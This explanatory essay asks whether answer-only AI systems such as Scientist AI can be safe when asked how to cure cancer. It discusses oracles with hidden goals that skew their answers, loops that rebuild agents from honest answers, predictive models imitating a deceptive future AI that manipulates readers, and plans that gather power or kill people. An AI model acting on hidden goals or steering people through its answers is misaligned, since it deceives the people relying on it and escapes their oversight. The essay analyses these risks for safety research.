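# Can an AI that only answers questions be safe when asked how to cure cancer?

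## The argument about curing cancer, and the terms it uses

An answer-only AI system produces nothing but answers to questions. It does not send email, run laboratory equipment or spend money, and the person who asked the question decides what to do next. Some AI researchers want to build very capable systems of this kind instead of AI that acts by itself, in the hope that people could get help with medicine and other sciences without the risk of losing control of the AI. The best-known current proposal is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, and LawZero, the Montreal research organisation where he is scientific director.

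Critics raise one objection to all such proposals. If someone asks the system how to cure cancer, it will output a series of steps, which could include building an AI agent to find the cure. The system would have done only what its designers allowed by answering the question, but anyone who followed the answer would end up with the kind of machine the designers set out to avoid.

### What counts as an agent

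An agent here means a system whose outputs are selected, by design or training, to bring about certain outcomes in the world. Very capable agents worry researchers because some things, such as staying switched on or gaining money, computing power and influence, help with almost any aim. These are usually called instrumental goals. An agent with a harmless-sounding task could pursue them against the wishes of the people running it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives this danger as the main reason for looking for an alternative.

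"Answer-only" describes what a system can do, regardless of how its makers trained it or whether it has goals. "Non-agentic" means having no goals about the world. A system can be answer-only without being non-agentic. For example, a forecasting program that can only answer questions about the polls is answer-only, but if its makers trained it to get a certain candidate elected, it can still skew its forecasts to help that candidate.

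Bengio and colleagues (2025) split agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system, which determine its capacity to change anything. In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness is a preference for one state of the world over another, all else being equal. They argue that the dangers of losing control to an AI require all three components, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk. They restrict two for redundancy. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but can only report probabilities, and they say the design eliminates goal-directedness. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), makes the weaker claim that the design limits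 affordances and goal-directedness.

Limiting the AI's affordances is the weaker of the two safeguards. The 2025 paper notes that an AI shut inside a sealed computer environment still has some affordances, because it can talk to its operators. If a drug company or health ministry acts on an answer, the answer can affect whatever that organization can affect. Most of the safety therefore has to come from the absence of goals, but the boundary between systems with and without goals is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues give a chess program as an example of a goal-directed system, since it prefers winning to losing, and contrast it with a classifier trained only to assign accurate probabilities. A commenter discussing *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on the web forum LessWrong pointed out how easy it would be to train an AI that classifies chess moves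 by quality. The same outputs could be described as a harmless judge's "classifications" or a player's "moves". One can still ask whether training rewarded the program for accurate labels or for games won, but a few lines of code that play the top-rated move each turn would be enough to make the classifier play chess.

### From tool AI to Scientist AI

An older name for an AI that only answers questions is an oracle. Much of the early writing on oracles assumed a superintelligence with its own goals, kept in a sealed box. Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) argued for an alternative. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was reviewing an institute that hoped to make advanced AI safe by giving it "Friendly" goals, meaning goals in harmony with what humans want. He thought this approach was hopeless. He put the chance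 that switching on such an agent would lead to disaster at more than 90%, even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the argument that it was Friendly.

Karnofsky's alternative was tool AI, and his model for it was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky compared the instructions for a tool with those for an agent. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a user, while the agent carries the action out. He argued that a tool in this sense has no motive to deceive anyone, and that describing it as "wanting" something is a category error.

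The tool and the agent both search for the most effective action, and their instructions differ only in the last step. If the most effective action is dangerous, the tool will find it and display it.

By September 2012 the institute's researchers had replied. Their central point was that an instruction to only make suggestions is an English sentence that somebody still has to turn into a program. The program needs a rule for choosing which explanation to show the user. If the rule is to bring the user's beliefs closer to the facts, the machine is already selecting outputs for their effect on a person, which is close to the definition of an agent. The researchers also disputed Karnofsky's view that practically all software can and usually does run as a tool, since engine controllers, factory robots and trading programs act all day without anyone's approval. They allowed that tool AI might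 turn out to be the right idea, but they objected to treating the phrase as though it were a design, and they made the same criticism of some pseudocode in which Karnofsky had sketched the idea.

On May 7, 2023, Bengio proposed a similar idea, safe "AI scientists", which *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists* quotes and comments on point by point. The 2025 paper proposed an architecture for it, with a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions from those theories. In a talk that April, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) described the result as "a probabilistic oracle that is non-agentic" and contrasted it with the oracles people had considered over the past decade, which could contain an agent.

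The current version has three parts, as Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe it:

- The predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability that the statement is true, written Q(y | x). This approximates the posterior, Pₙ(y | x), which is the probability that follows from a fixed set of starting beliefs once n items of data have been taken into account. The training never favours a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.
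- The scaffold is ordinary program code that decides which questions to put to the predictor and what to do with the answers.
- The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with staying silent. Above a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

This is much closer to a specification than anything Karnofsky offered in 2012, but it is still incomplete. For example, the 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that converts raw text into training data but doesn't give an algorithm for it. LawZero was still developing the system in July 2026, when it announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components (LawZero, 2026). The arguments about what Scientist AI would say are therefore about a design, since nobody has yet been able to ask a finished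 version how to cure cancer.

### The argument in premises

In an interview with 80,000 Hours in May 2026, Bengio summed up the approach in one line: "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". The cancer argument is aimed at exactly this step, because it grants the honesty and denies that safety follows. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The system does nothing except answer questions, and it answers honestly, giving its best estimate of what is true.
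2. "How can cancer be cured?" asks how to reach a result, so a full answer to it is a plan, a sequence of actions offered as a way to get there.
3. Such an answer is correct if the plan would work. Whether carrying it out would be safe is a separate matter.
4. For a problem as hard as cancer, a plan that would work may include building an AI agent.
5. Someone who receives the plan may carry it out.
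6. An agent that people build on an AI's advice can be as dangerous as one they build for any other reason.
7. An honest answer-only system can therefore lead to the very danger that its makers wanted to avoid.

The conclusion is about what can happen. Premises 4 and 5 both contain the word "may", and the argument gives no probability for either. That is enough to refute any claim that honest answers are guaranteed to be safe whatever the question. It falls well short of showing that an answer-only system is as dangerous as an agent. Showing that would take some reason to expect that the plan will call for an agent and that people will go along with it.

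A defender of Scientist AI can dispute several of the premises. Premise 2 fits the design awkwardly, because a predictor that returns the probability of a statement produces no plan until the scaffold or a person proposes candidate plans for it to assess. Premise 3 describes an answer before it has been checked, and the guardrail is meant to check it. Whether premise 6 holds depends on which agent the plan calls for. Bengio and colleagues think that some narrow agents, with little knowledge outside one field and few actions open to them, might be safe to operate, and they mention drug-discovery robots as a case where one could impose such limits. A plan that called for an agent limited in this way would be much less worrying than one that called for a general agent with internet access.

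Some critics add that a system that never acts could not work out what causes what. If they are right, the plan would probably be poor. That would make the system less useful, but it would not support the seven steps above.

### Three claims that often run together

People who distrust answer-only systems may have any of three claims in mind, and the argument above makes only the second of them.

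One risk is that the AI has hidden goals and shapes its answers to serve them. These goals need not be malicious. Bengio and colleagues consider an oracle that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, which it might do by making the world more predictable. Such a system might recommend building an agent to cure cancer when its actual reason is that the agent would help make the world more predictable.

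Another possibility is that an honest answerer reports a dangerous plan. The system itself has no goal, and the agent appears in its answer because it really would help to cure cancer. The 2025 paper comes close to conceding this. It says that if people ask the AI for action plans, the risks of instrumental goals could return even without a reward function. Sampling plans that are likely to succeed might mimic maximising a reward, and a goal that is hard to reach within the safety rules might push the search towards loopholes in them. To counter both risks, the paper proposes guardrails and questions that stipulate a world the AI's output cannot influence.

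The remaining claim is that people or programs recreate an agent by acting on the answers. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the reply, and includes the result in the next question. Such a loop can pursue a goal with great persistence even if each answer is ordinary advice, such as "Order these reagents" or "repeat the assay at a lower dose."

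If LawZero succeeds completely and its predictor has no goals, the hidden-goals claim no longer applies, but the other claims are unaffected. The plan that would cure cancer is the same as before, and a programmer can still write the loop. Bengio and colleagues say in the 2026 paper that their safety argument covers only misalignment arising in the predictor itself, and excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agentic scaffolds. LawZero repeats these limits in its own summary and adds that its team is now researching agentic extensions.

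The authors assume the second claim rather than prove it. They argue that training will rarely produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. But a predictor that honestly reports a dangerous plan doesn't underestimate harm at all. For a perfectly honest predictor, the proof relies on the assumption, which the authors call guardrail adequacy, that the guardrail already keeps the risk from honest answers below the chosen level. Whether that assumption holds depends on how good the guardrail is.

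Suppose instead that the plans are harmless, perhaps because experts read every one and reject any that calls for an agent. A system with hidden goals could still mislead people in answers that contain no plan, by overstating a drug's safety or misreporting the odds in a forecast. The loop would also continue, since it can run on small steps that no expert would think to reject.

A strong version of the claim about acting on answers, raised in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is that an oracle is an agent if you run the experiments it suggests or follow its advice in any way. The best reply in the thread was that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes even if you try to prevent them, so the outputs have to change with what you are likely to do. An oracle's answers depend on something like truth,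 which does not vary with the listener's intentions, except when a prediction comes true because someone announced it. The same commenter accepted that a loop of questions and actions could produce dangerous agency but thought a single written plan was much less worrying, though another participant was less sure about the plan.

The reply seems right that following an oracle's advice does not turn it into a schemer, just as following a doctor's advice does not turn the doctor into one. But the reply does not protect against a hidden goal, because it assumes that the designers have succeeded in building an oracle that answers by truth alone. It also does not help with the cancer plan. If building an agent really is part of what would work, an answer selected for its truth will include that step, and a laboratory that follows the answer once, by hand, with no loop, will have built the agent.

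## What "How can cancer be cured?" can be asking for

The question "How can cancer be cured?" is imprecise, and a program needs something exact to compute. There are at least five ways to make it exact, and most of them don't produce a plan. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* nevertheless presents the cancer objection as a point of logic.

### Five readings

Let x be the information the system starts from, a a plan, and C the statement "a cure for cancer exists by 2040". P gives the probabilities that an honest and well-informed answerer would report. The person asking might want any of these:

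- A fact about biology. Is some statement y true, such as "blocking this protein stops the tumour growing"? The answer is P(y | x).
- A forecast of what people will try. For each plan, the answer is P(a | x), the chance that people carry it out.
- A score for a plan the person already has in mind. The answer is P(C | do(a), x), the chance of a cure if someone carries out plan a. The "do" means that someone simply sets the plan going, whatever would otherwise have led people towards it or away from it.
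- A sample from the plans that end in a cure. The system assumes that C is true and draws a plan at random from P(a | C, x). By Bayes' rule this equals P(a | x) × P(C | a, x) / P(C | x), so a plan comes up often if people are likely to try it and it is likely to work.
- The best plan. The system compares the scores of all the plans and returns the one with the highest, written argmaxₐ P(C | do(a), x).

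An honest system could give a true answer to any of these, and the answers can disagree completely.

### An invented example with three routes

Suppose the world will take exactly one of three routes: continue existing trials, set up a large human-led research programme, or build an autonomous research agent. All the numbers here are made up.

| Route | Chance that people try it | Chance of a cure if they do | Chance of both | Share of all cures |
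|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing trials | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 27% |
| Human-led programme | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 27% |
| Autonomous agent | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 45% |

Someone who asks for a forecast will be told "existing trials", because that is what people will most likely do, even though it is the least likely of the three routes to work. Someone who asks for the human-led programme's score will be told 0.10. The system does not choose a route in giving that score, and the person may not learn that the others exist. Someone who asks about a protein will be told the probability that the statement about the protein is true.

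Only the two readings that return a plan bring in the agent. The total chance of a cure is 0.11, and 0.05 of that comes from worlds with the agent. A system that samples from successful plans will therefore propose building an agent about 45% of the time, which is four and a half times the agent's share in the forecast. A system that looks for the best plan will propose it every time.

Sampling and maximising give different answers when the best plan is rarely tried. Suppose people would build the agent in only one world in a thousand, and existing trials make up the difference. The agent then accounts for less than 1% of the samples, because hardly any cures come about that way. Maximising still selects the agent, because the result doesn't depend on how likely people were to try it.

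The agent plan ranks first here because its assumed chance of success is 0.5. If that chance were 0.08, the human-led programme would be the best plan, and the agent would make up about 12% of the samples. The forum post is right that the answer could include building an agent, but only if the system returns plans and agents are a good way to cure cancer.

### Conditioning and intervening

The sample conditions on a cure, while the score treats a plan as an intervention. Conditioning on an event means keeping only the worlds in which it happens, along with whatever tends to come with it, including its causes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of buried treasure. If we know that we will discover treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was almost certainly there yesterday. Deciding to dig there tomorrow gives no such assurance, because an intervention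 changes only what comes after it.

In the three-route example, the two calculations give the same success rate for each plan because nothing else affects both the choice of route and the chance of a cure. In real research, other factors do affect both. Suppose an agent finds a cure 80% of the time if biologists already understand how the disease works, and 5% of the time if they don't. Biologists understand the disease in 20% of all worlds, but in 60% of the worlds with an agent, because laboratories mostly build agents where the disease is understood. Conditioning on the agent gives a success rate of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5. Building one regardless of the state of biology gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. A health ministry that used the first number to predict the effect of building an agent would overestimate its chances by a factor of 2.5.

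The forum post complains that Scientist AI rests on conditional probabilities, which can express only association. To address this, Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design requires the predictor to answer questions written with "do", and they suggest training it on such questions drawn from sampled causal models. Adding a "do" to the context should change the predictor's estimates about the future but not about the past. The formal requirement covers only the release of the system's own answers, so scoring a cancer plan would need the same treatment for human actions. Bengio and colleagues also admit that the "do" notation doesn't yet fit inside the formal language they define. Beyond writing the question correctly, the predictor must learn the right causal answer from data, which is the harder part of the post's complaint.

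### Karnofsky's program

Karnofsky's tool AI, the program that would show plans as Google Maps shows routes, had two versions that compute different things. The shorter one comes from an email exchange in which Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, discussed whether a powerful AI could just report its calculations (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). It has two lines, one that calculates the score, which is a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, and one that prints it. A person has to think of the action, and the program doesn't compare it with any other. Karnofsky still thought this version would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted.

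Later he wrote out a longer version, which he called a "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In words, it does this:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number.
2. Take each possible action in turn.
3. Predict the outcome of that action from the data.
4. Use the rule to give the outcome its number.
5. If the number is higher than the highest so far, store the action and its number.
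6. After the last action, report the stored one to the user.

If the rule scores the three routes by their chance of a cure, the program stores existing trials at 0.05, replaces them with the human-led programme at 0.10, replaces that with the agent at 0.5, and reports the agent. The longer program's extra lines save the user from thinking up actions, but they also turn a program that chooses nothing into one that searches for the best plan.

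Much depends on the first line. Karnofsky assumed a function that interprets what a speaker wants as well as a human would, and if it gets this wrong, the remaining lines will maximise the wrong thing. In their 2012 reply, the institute's researchers borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. If answers are scored only on cost and whether the disease is gone, an answer that drives the patient to suicide can get full marks.

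The researchers' main objection to the loop was that no real planner can check every action. Suppose a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each. That makes 10²⁰ plans, and a computer that scored a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. Google Maps doesn't check every route either. Route planners search promising roads first, and some of the faster methods guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best. Finding a good plan can be hard even when any plan can be scored perfectly. The researchers pointed to the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns will do, but it took about 30 years of mathematics and programming to produce a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves.

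The answer therefore depends on the search order as well as the scoring rule. Suppose a planner stops at the first route with at least an 8% chance of a cure. If the human-led programme and the agent both meet that threshold, the planner will report whichever it considers first, even though its honest probabilities are the same in either order. This weakens the claim that an answer-only system must recommend an agent whenever an agent has the best odds. It offers designers little reassurance, though, because they can't tell from the scoring rule alone what the system will recommend.

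If the program reports a DNA sequence and says the resulting protein cures cancer, the user will want to know why. The researchers doubted that people could verify the claim themselves. They compared asking for an explanation to asking the chess computer Deep Blue why it made a move and getting back a search tree with billions of lines of play.

### Who proposes the plans

Scientist AI's predictor is closer to Karnofsky's two-line program because it only scores statements that someone else supplies, such as "if this programme goes ahead, a cure will exist by 2040".

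A human scientist could supply the candidates, one idea at a time. But Bengio and colleagues hoped in 2025 that the system would help scientists generate hypotheses and design experiments, and a system that only evaluates other people's ideas would be much less useful.

The 2026 design already has a component, called the Explainer, that takes a statement to assess and suggests other statements that might bear on it. The predictor then judges how likely each of those is to be true. Bengio and colleagues compare this with a proof sketch, which can make people more confident in a conjecture than they would be from the conjecture alone. The Explainer is meant to suggest explanations rather than plans, but the difference can be small. If it is asked what would explain the statement "a cure for cancer exists by 2040", good explanations would include ways people might have found the cure. If the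 predictor then weighs those on the assumption that the cure exists, the result is close to a sample from the successful plans.

A programmer could also get plans out of the predictor without the Explainer. The 2026 paper argues that its format loses no information and keeps the expressive power of an ordinary language model, because a user can ask how likely each possible next word is to continue a text. But a simple loop could pick a word according to those probabilities, add it to the text and query the predictor again until the plan was complete. The separation between scoring and proposing therefore depends on how people use the predictor.

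Selection for results can enter at this point even if every probability is honest. Suppose the proposer isn't optimized to find cures and suggests the three routes as often as people would try them. If the scaffold asks for one suggestion and shows it to the user, the user sees the agent 10% of the time. If it asks for ten, scores them and shows only the highest-scoring one, the user sees the agent whenever at least one of the ten suggestions proposes it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 50 suggestions, the probability is more than 99%. The predictor hasn't changed, but the system as a whole has moved from forecasting to something very like Karnofsky's loop. Training the proposer to earn high scores could have the same effect with a single suggestion, and it would be harder to notice because the selection would have happened before anyone asked the question.

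Bengio and colleagues recognize that selection can happen outside the predictor, and they require every such choice in the scaffold to follow explicit criteria that people have audited. Their examples concern accuracy and safety, such as fit with the training data or a lower predicted chance of harm, not reaching the user's goal. They also say that a scaffold may call on an untrusted model that is an agent, which may make the whole system an agent even if the predictor isn't one.

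The audit rule improves on leaving the selection buried in a neural network, because an auditor who reads "show the plan with the highest chance of a cure" knows what the system is selecting for. But a cancer institute would probably want that criterion, for an obvious and humane reason. The safety of the answer would then depend on the check for harm that comes after the scoring.

### Asking for a text from the future

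Instead of asking for a plan, the user could give a language model the title page of a 2050 textbook called *How Cancer Was Cured* and let it write the rest. Hubinger and colleagues analyse the problems with such requests. Their main example is research on making AI safe, but they say the same problems apply to any task of similar difficulty.

The model may not predict the future at all. In early 2023 the authors thought that language models mostly imitated present-day text with a future date on it. When they asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 but accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept it dated 2100. They suggest training models on text in the order people wrote it, or marking every document with its true date and web address,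 so that models treat a future date as evidence of when a text was written.

Even then, the user can condition only on what is written in a text, and a text can present a cure that doesn't work. The authors gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it replied that no single solution exists. When they labelled the same heading as a technical report from ARC, a research group in the field, the model wrote a report that claimed to present a full solution. The report was a prediction of a document making that claim, and the authors couldn't tell whether it was also the model's best attempt at the problem. Likewise, a textbook the model writes on how cancer was cured might be a good prediction of how such a textbook would read without being the model's best attempt at finding a cure.

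The more serious problem is that a model that predicts text has to infer who would have written it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 was most likely played by humans, but a strong enough game in 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. The better the work a user asks for, the more likely the model is to imitate an AI. In the three-route example, an agent found the cure in 45% of the worlds that have one, and that agent may have written the textbook too.

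A future AI might have harmful goals and publish a text to manipulate its readers. A model with no goals of its own would then be doing its best to reproduce something that an agent had chosen for its effect. The model doesn't need to have seen any writing by such an AI, as long as it gives some probability to one existing. It doesn't have to be superintelligent either, since nobody should trust even a human researcher who was trying hard to write what a malicious superintelligence would write.

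The chance that a hidden AI wrote the answer depends on the request. Using invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hidden AI already exists that would fake whatever text the user asks for, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that honest researchers will publish a complete cure next year. If the user asks for next year's paper announcing the cure, the AI is about ten times as likely as the researchers to be its author. If the user asks for a paper on a modest improvement to one treatment, which honest researchers have a 1 in 10 chance of publishing, the probability that the AI wrote it drops to about 1%.

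Most of the remedies in *Conditioning Predictive Models* are meant to make it less likely that the model predicts text written by an AI. The prompt could include news of a disaster that destroyed the world's chip factories, or of a nuclear war that some researchers survived, so that people have years to work without powerful AI. The danger would still be at least as high as the chance that such an AI already exists, since it could fake the news too. Training only on older data lowers that chance but leaves out recent science. The user could also split the problem into many small requests and run them in parallel. But if each run has an independent chance p of imitating a deceptive AI, the user should expect to meet one after about 1/p runs, and feeding the results of one run into the next makes the imagined situation stranger each time.

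The authors' last suggestion is to ask for less. They think requests for work that no conceivable human society could do are essentially impossible to make safe in this way, because they almost guarantee that the model will predict an AI. If that is right, the method is safest for advances people were likely to make anyway, which may or may not include a cure for cancer.

Scientist AI avoids part of this problem. Its training data separates "someone wrote that this drug works" from "this drug works", and a user can ask whether the drug works instead of requesting a document. The predictor would still infer from a cure which agent probably found it, but the user would get a probability for each route rather than a text by an unknown author. This protection applies only while the scaffold queries the predictor for probabilities. If a programmer uses the word-by-word loop to write out the 2050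 textbook, the user is again reading a text by an unknown author.

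## Why a plan that works might call for building an agent

The agent's 0.5 chance of finding a cure in the three-route example was invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Some researchers have a more general concern. They think most plans that would achieve a sufficiently hard goal are dangerous, even if the planner has no goals.

### Bensinger's random plan

Rob Bensinger made this argument in April 2023 in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky reviewed in 2012 under an earlier name. Bensinger thinks the danger of advanced AI lies in plans, meaning sequences of actions that push the world into a state that is hard to reach. He thinks it is a mistake to blame something murky about agents or self-awareness. His example of such a state is a world with fast whole-brain emulation, software that reproduces the workings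 of a human brain at high speed.

The argument goes like this:

1. Take every plan that someone could write down in a formal language, and give shorter plans more weight.
2. Keep only the plans that would produce fast brain emulation if someone carried them out.
3. Pick one of these at random, knowing nothing else about it.
4. Because the goal is so hard, the plan will usually involve gaining a lot of knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things.
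5. Steps that gather resources and remove threats make almost any plan more likely to succeed, so the plan will probably include some.
6. People use food, water and air that could serve the plan instead. They are also potential threats, since they could build a rival AI with a different plan.
7. Pressing a button that carries out the plan would therefore very probably kill everyone.

Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are safe, but he thinks the vast majority are not.

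An answer-only system can't carry out its own plans, but people can. In the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger explained that he talks about action sequences rather than programs because locating the danger in a program makes it tempting to assume that cutting the program off from the world would keep everyone safe. If the danger comes from the actions, people who help carry out a plan that no human devised will carry out its dangerous steps too. He concluded that turning a plan-executor into a plan-recommender doesn't solve the whole problem.

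Bensinger's random draw is closely related to sampling from the plans that end in a cure. Such sampling weights each plan by the chance that people try it and the chance that it then works. Bensinger's draw replaces the chance that people try it with a weight that depends only on the plan's length. By the usual convention, each extra bit of length halves the weight.

That replacement can change the answer a lot. In the three-route example, the agent plan made up 45% of the successful plans when the weights came from what people would try. If the three plans are equally long, its share rises to 0.5 / (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.5), or about 77%. If the agent plan is three bits shorter than the others, its share is 96%. Much of the disagreement about Bensinger's argument is about which weights are closest to a real AI system's.

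### Instrumental goals as steps in a plan

Instrumental goals are usually described as things an agent seeks, but they can also be steps that make plans work. A committee's plan for a cancer programme would probably include raising money, securing laboratory supplies and making sure the next government didn't cancel the programme. Those steps would help just as much if the committee had copied them from a manual and had no interest in cancer.

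Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that agents which try to achieve goals were the core of the worry, and that Bensinger was calling this core a misconception. A commenter in the LessWrong thread sided with Bensinger, arguing that the usefulness of resources and power depends on the problem, not on the agent solving it. This seems right, and it explains why a plan would include some fundraising. But it doesn't explain why a plan would gather as many resources as possible and treat people as obstacles, which Bensinger's argument requires.

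Whether successful plans go that far depends on how much an extra step helps and how much longer it makes the plan. Suppose a plan works with probability p, and a further step raises that to q but adds k bits to the plan's length. Among successful plans, the longer version is more common than the shorter one only if q / p is greater than 2ᵏ. Since q can't be more than 1, the step has to take fewer than log₂(1/p) bits. If the plan already works half the time, the limit is one bit, which is too short for almost any step. If it works one time in a million, the limit is about 20 bits. This is why Bensinger's argument is about extremely hard goals, and why it is weaker for goals that modest plans have a fair chance of reaching.

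One commenter made a similar objection in words. A plan for taking over the world might be much more complicated than a modest plan, so it could be rarer among successful plans even if it worked more often. For example, a 100-bit modest plan that works 10% of the time would be about 114 times as common among successful plans as a 110-bit takeover plan that works 90% of the time. If the takeover plan were only two bits longer than the modest one, it would account for 69% of the successful plans drawn from the two. The commenter suspected that Bensinger was assuming, without saying so, that the AI maximises the chance of success. An AI that stopped at the first plan that seemed good enough might choose a very different one.

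This objection can be partly answered, because an instruction without limits can be shorter than one with limits. For example, "raise as much money as possible" is shorter than "raise $40 million, spend it on these four laboratories and then stop". A preference for short plans could therefore favour some kinds of excess. But nobody in the thread showed that this effect is strong enough to make the vast majority of successful plans lethal.

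### Russell's tumours

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and author of *Human Compatible* (2019), gives the example of a machine whose goal is to cure cancer. As the book-summary service Aibrary retells it, the machine is superintelligent and gets through the biomedical literature in minutes, then concludes that the fastest way to test millions of possible treatments is to give every living person tumours and run a single enormous trial.

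The machine in this story does exactly what its goal specifies, without building an agent or trying to gain power, but the goal leaves out nearly everything else people care about. A plan chosen only for its chance of a cure, or for its speed, could contain the same step even if the AI that wrote it had no way to carry it out.

An answer-only system would offer a lot of protection in this case. Doctors would have to read the plan and agree to give people cancer, and they would refuse because the step is obviously monstrous.

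A step that calls for an AI agent is harder to recognize as dangerous because it can look sensible, given that companies and laboratories already use agents for research. Any harm comes later, through actions the plan doesn't list, so a careful reader could approve every line without knowing what the agent will do.

### Handing over the unsolved parts

Curing cancer will depend on experiments that nobody has run yet. Suppose a research programme runs 20 experiments in sequence, each with two possible results, and the best next experiment depends on all the earlier results. A plan that covered every case would need more than a million entries. A usable plan instead names someone to look at the results and decide what to do next. It can fit on a page because the decision-maker will do the hard thinking later.

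This is a good reason to expect almost any plan for a hard research problem to involve delegation, but not yet a reason to expect delegation to an AI. "Give the money to a good cancer institute" is also a short plan that leaves the unsolved parts to someone else. An AI agent has the advantage only if the available people are unlikely to find a cure or would take too long. It could read far more papers than a human team and work on many problems in parallel. If no human organisation could reach the goal, the plan would almost have to leave the decisions to something else.

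Curing cancer may not require superhuman help. Doctors already cure many patients with some cancers, and researchers keep finding better treatments without it. A request to cure one type of cancer, or to improve survival by a few years, might have good answers that involve only human teams. A request to cure every cancer by 2040 is less likely to have such answers.

Whether a plan calls for building an agent also depends on what the answering system can do. If it can already identify a drug that will work, the shortest plan is to make the drug and test it. If it has little information about AI, it can't give useful instructions for building an agent. A plan is most likely to include an agent when the system can't find the cure itself but can work out how to build an agent that might. A more capable answer-only system could therefore recommend agents less often than a weaker one, at least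 for problems it can solve by reasoning from existing data.

The magazine The Argument says that when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, talks about curing cancer, he relies on recursive self-improvement, in which one model trains a better model, and so on, until a model is capable enough to solve everything. An honest system could recommend the same route if its evidence suggested that the route would work.

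The evidence might point the other way. The same article quotes a colleague who expects AI to transform much else but is sceptical about cancer research. She argues that language models do well on tasks where someone can check the result, and that many of the tasks involved in curing cancer don't allow this. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, goes further in Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, arguing that superintelligent AI may be unable to cure cancer in the way its promoters describe and that the promise of a cure serves to justify a dangerous race.

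If Javorsky is right, an AI answering honestly would say so and recommend something other than building an agent. The argument would then fail for cancer, though it could still apply to other goals. Whether a good plan includes an agent depends on what holds cancer research back. A powerful agent could help enormously if the main obstacle is a shortage of good ideas, but even a brilliant one would have to wait for trial results if the main obstacle is the years that doctors need to follow patients.

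### Is the argument circular?

Another commenter in the thread agreed that a random successful plan would probably be disastrous, but for an uninteresting reason. The plan would most likely amount to "run this sketchy python program on your cluster, then do what it says", and the program would be an extremely capable AI. The commenter therefore considered the argument mostly circular, because it is meant to explain why powerful AI is dangerous, but the danger comes from a powerful AI hidden in the plan. The commenter also expected such an AI to take over without necessarily killing everyone, and thought that reasoning about the strange case of very short programs was a poor guide to how AI will go in practice.

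Bensinger replied that the hidden AI only adds a step. He said random short plans that achieve very hard goals still kill people, whether directly or by building an AI that builds another AI. He found the route interesting but didn't think it was the crux.

Both are partly right. If short successful plans mostly work by starting up a powerful AI, that supports premise 4 of the cancer argument, which says that a plan for a very hard problem may include building an agent. It doesn't independently support premise 6, which says that such an agent would be dangerous. That support has to come from the usual arguments about agents. Someone who thinks a well-designed agent would be safe might reasonably ask who designed this one, but they won't change their mind just because a random plan would build an agent.

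### Why real systems are not random

Bensinger says in a footnote to the MIRI essay that random plans are not a particularly good approximation of machine learning systems. He argues that people trust plans in everyday life because the plans are weak or because they come from human brains. Neither reason will hold for a very capable AI, he argues, and its plans will then resemble random ones more than they resemble the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses.

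Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thought the comparison was wildly wrong. Pope mainly objected in the thread that any training process can be described as random sampling with some set of weights, so the description proves nothing until somebody specifies the weights. Weighting plans by their length in a formal language may have very little to do with how training shapes a neural network. Pope also argued that training on human data gives networks at least somewhat human habits of thought.

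A participant asked why it wasn't enough that AI systems differ from people, since a system with arbitrary differences would be unlikely to produce the same kinds of plan. Pope answered that people also learn in different ways, yet don't all end up with irreconcilable values. Someone else suggested a more careful version of Bensinger's claim, saying that human plans get many of their features from human biology and culture, and that neural networks will lack so many of those features that their plans will differ from human plans far more than one person's plans differ from another's.

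The sharpest disagreement in the thread was about language models. One commenter called them "extremely human, not alien at all", because they learn from human writing and pick up human value judgements from it. An opponent replied that similar data and a similar training objective don't guarantee similar thinking. The first commenter's reasoning, the opponent argued, would also apply to an idealised learner with unlimited computing power, which nobody would expect to represent the world as a person does. The first commenter agreed that resembling people isn't enough to make a model safe, since people are often dangerous to each other.

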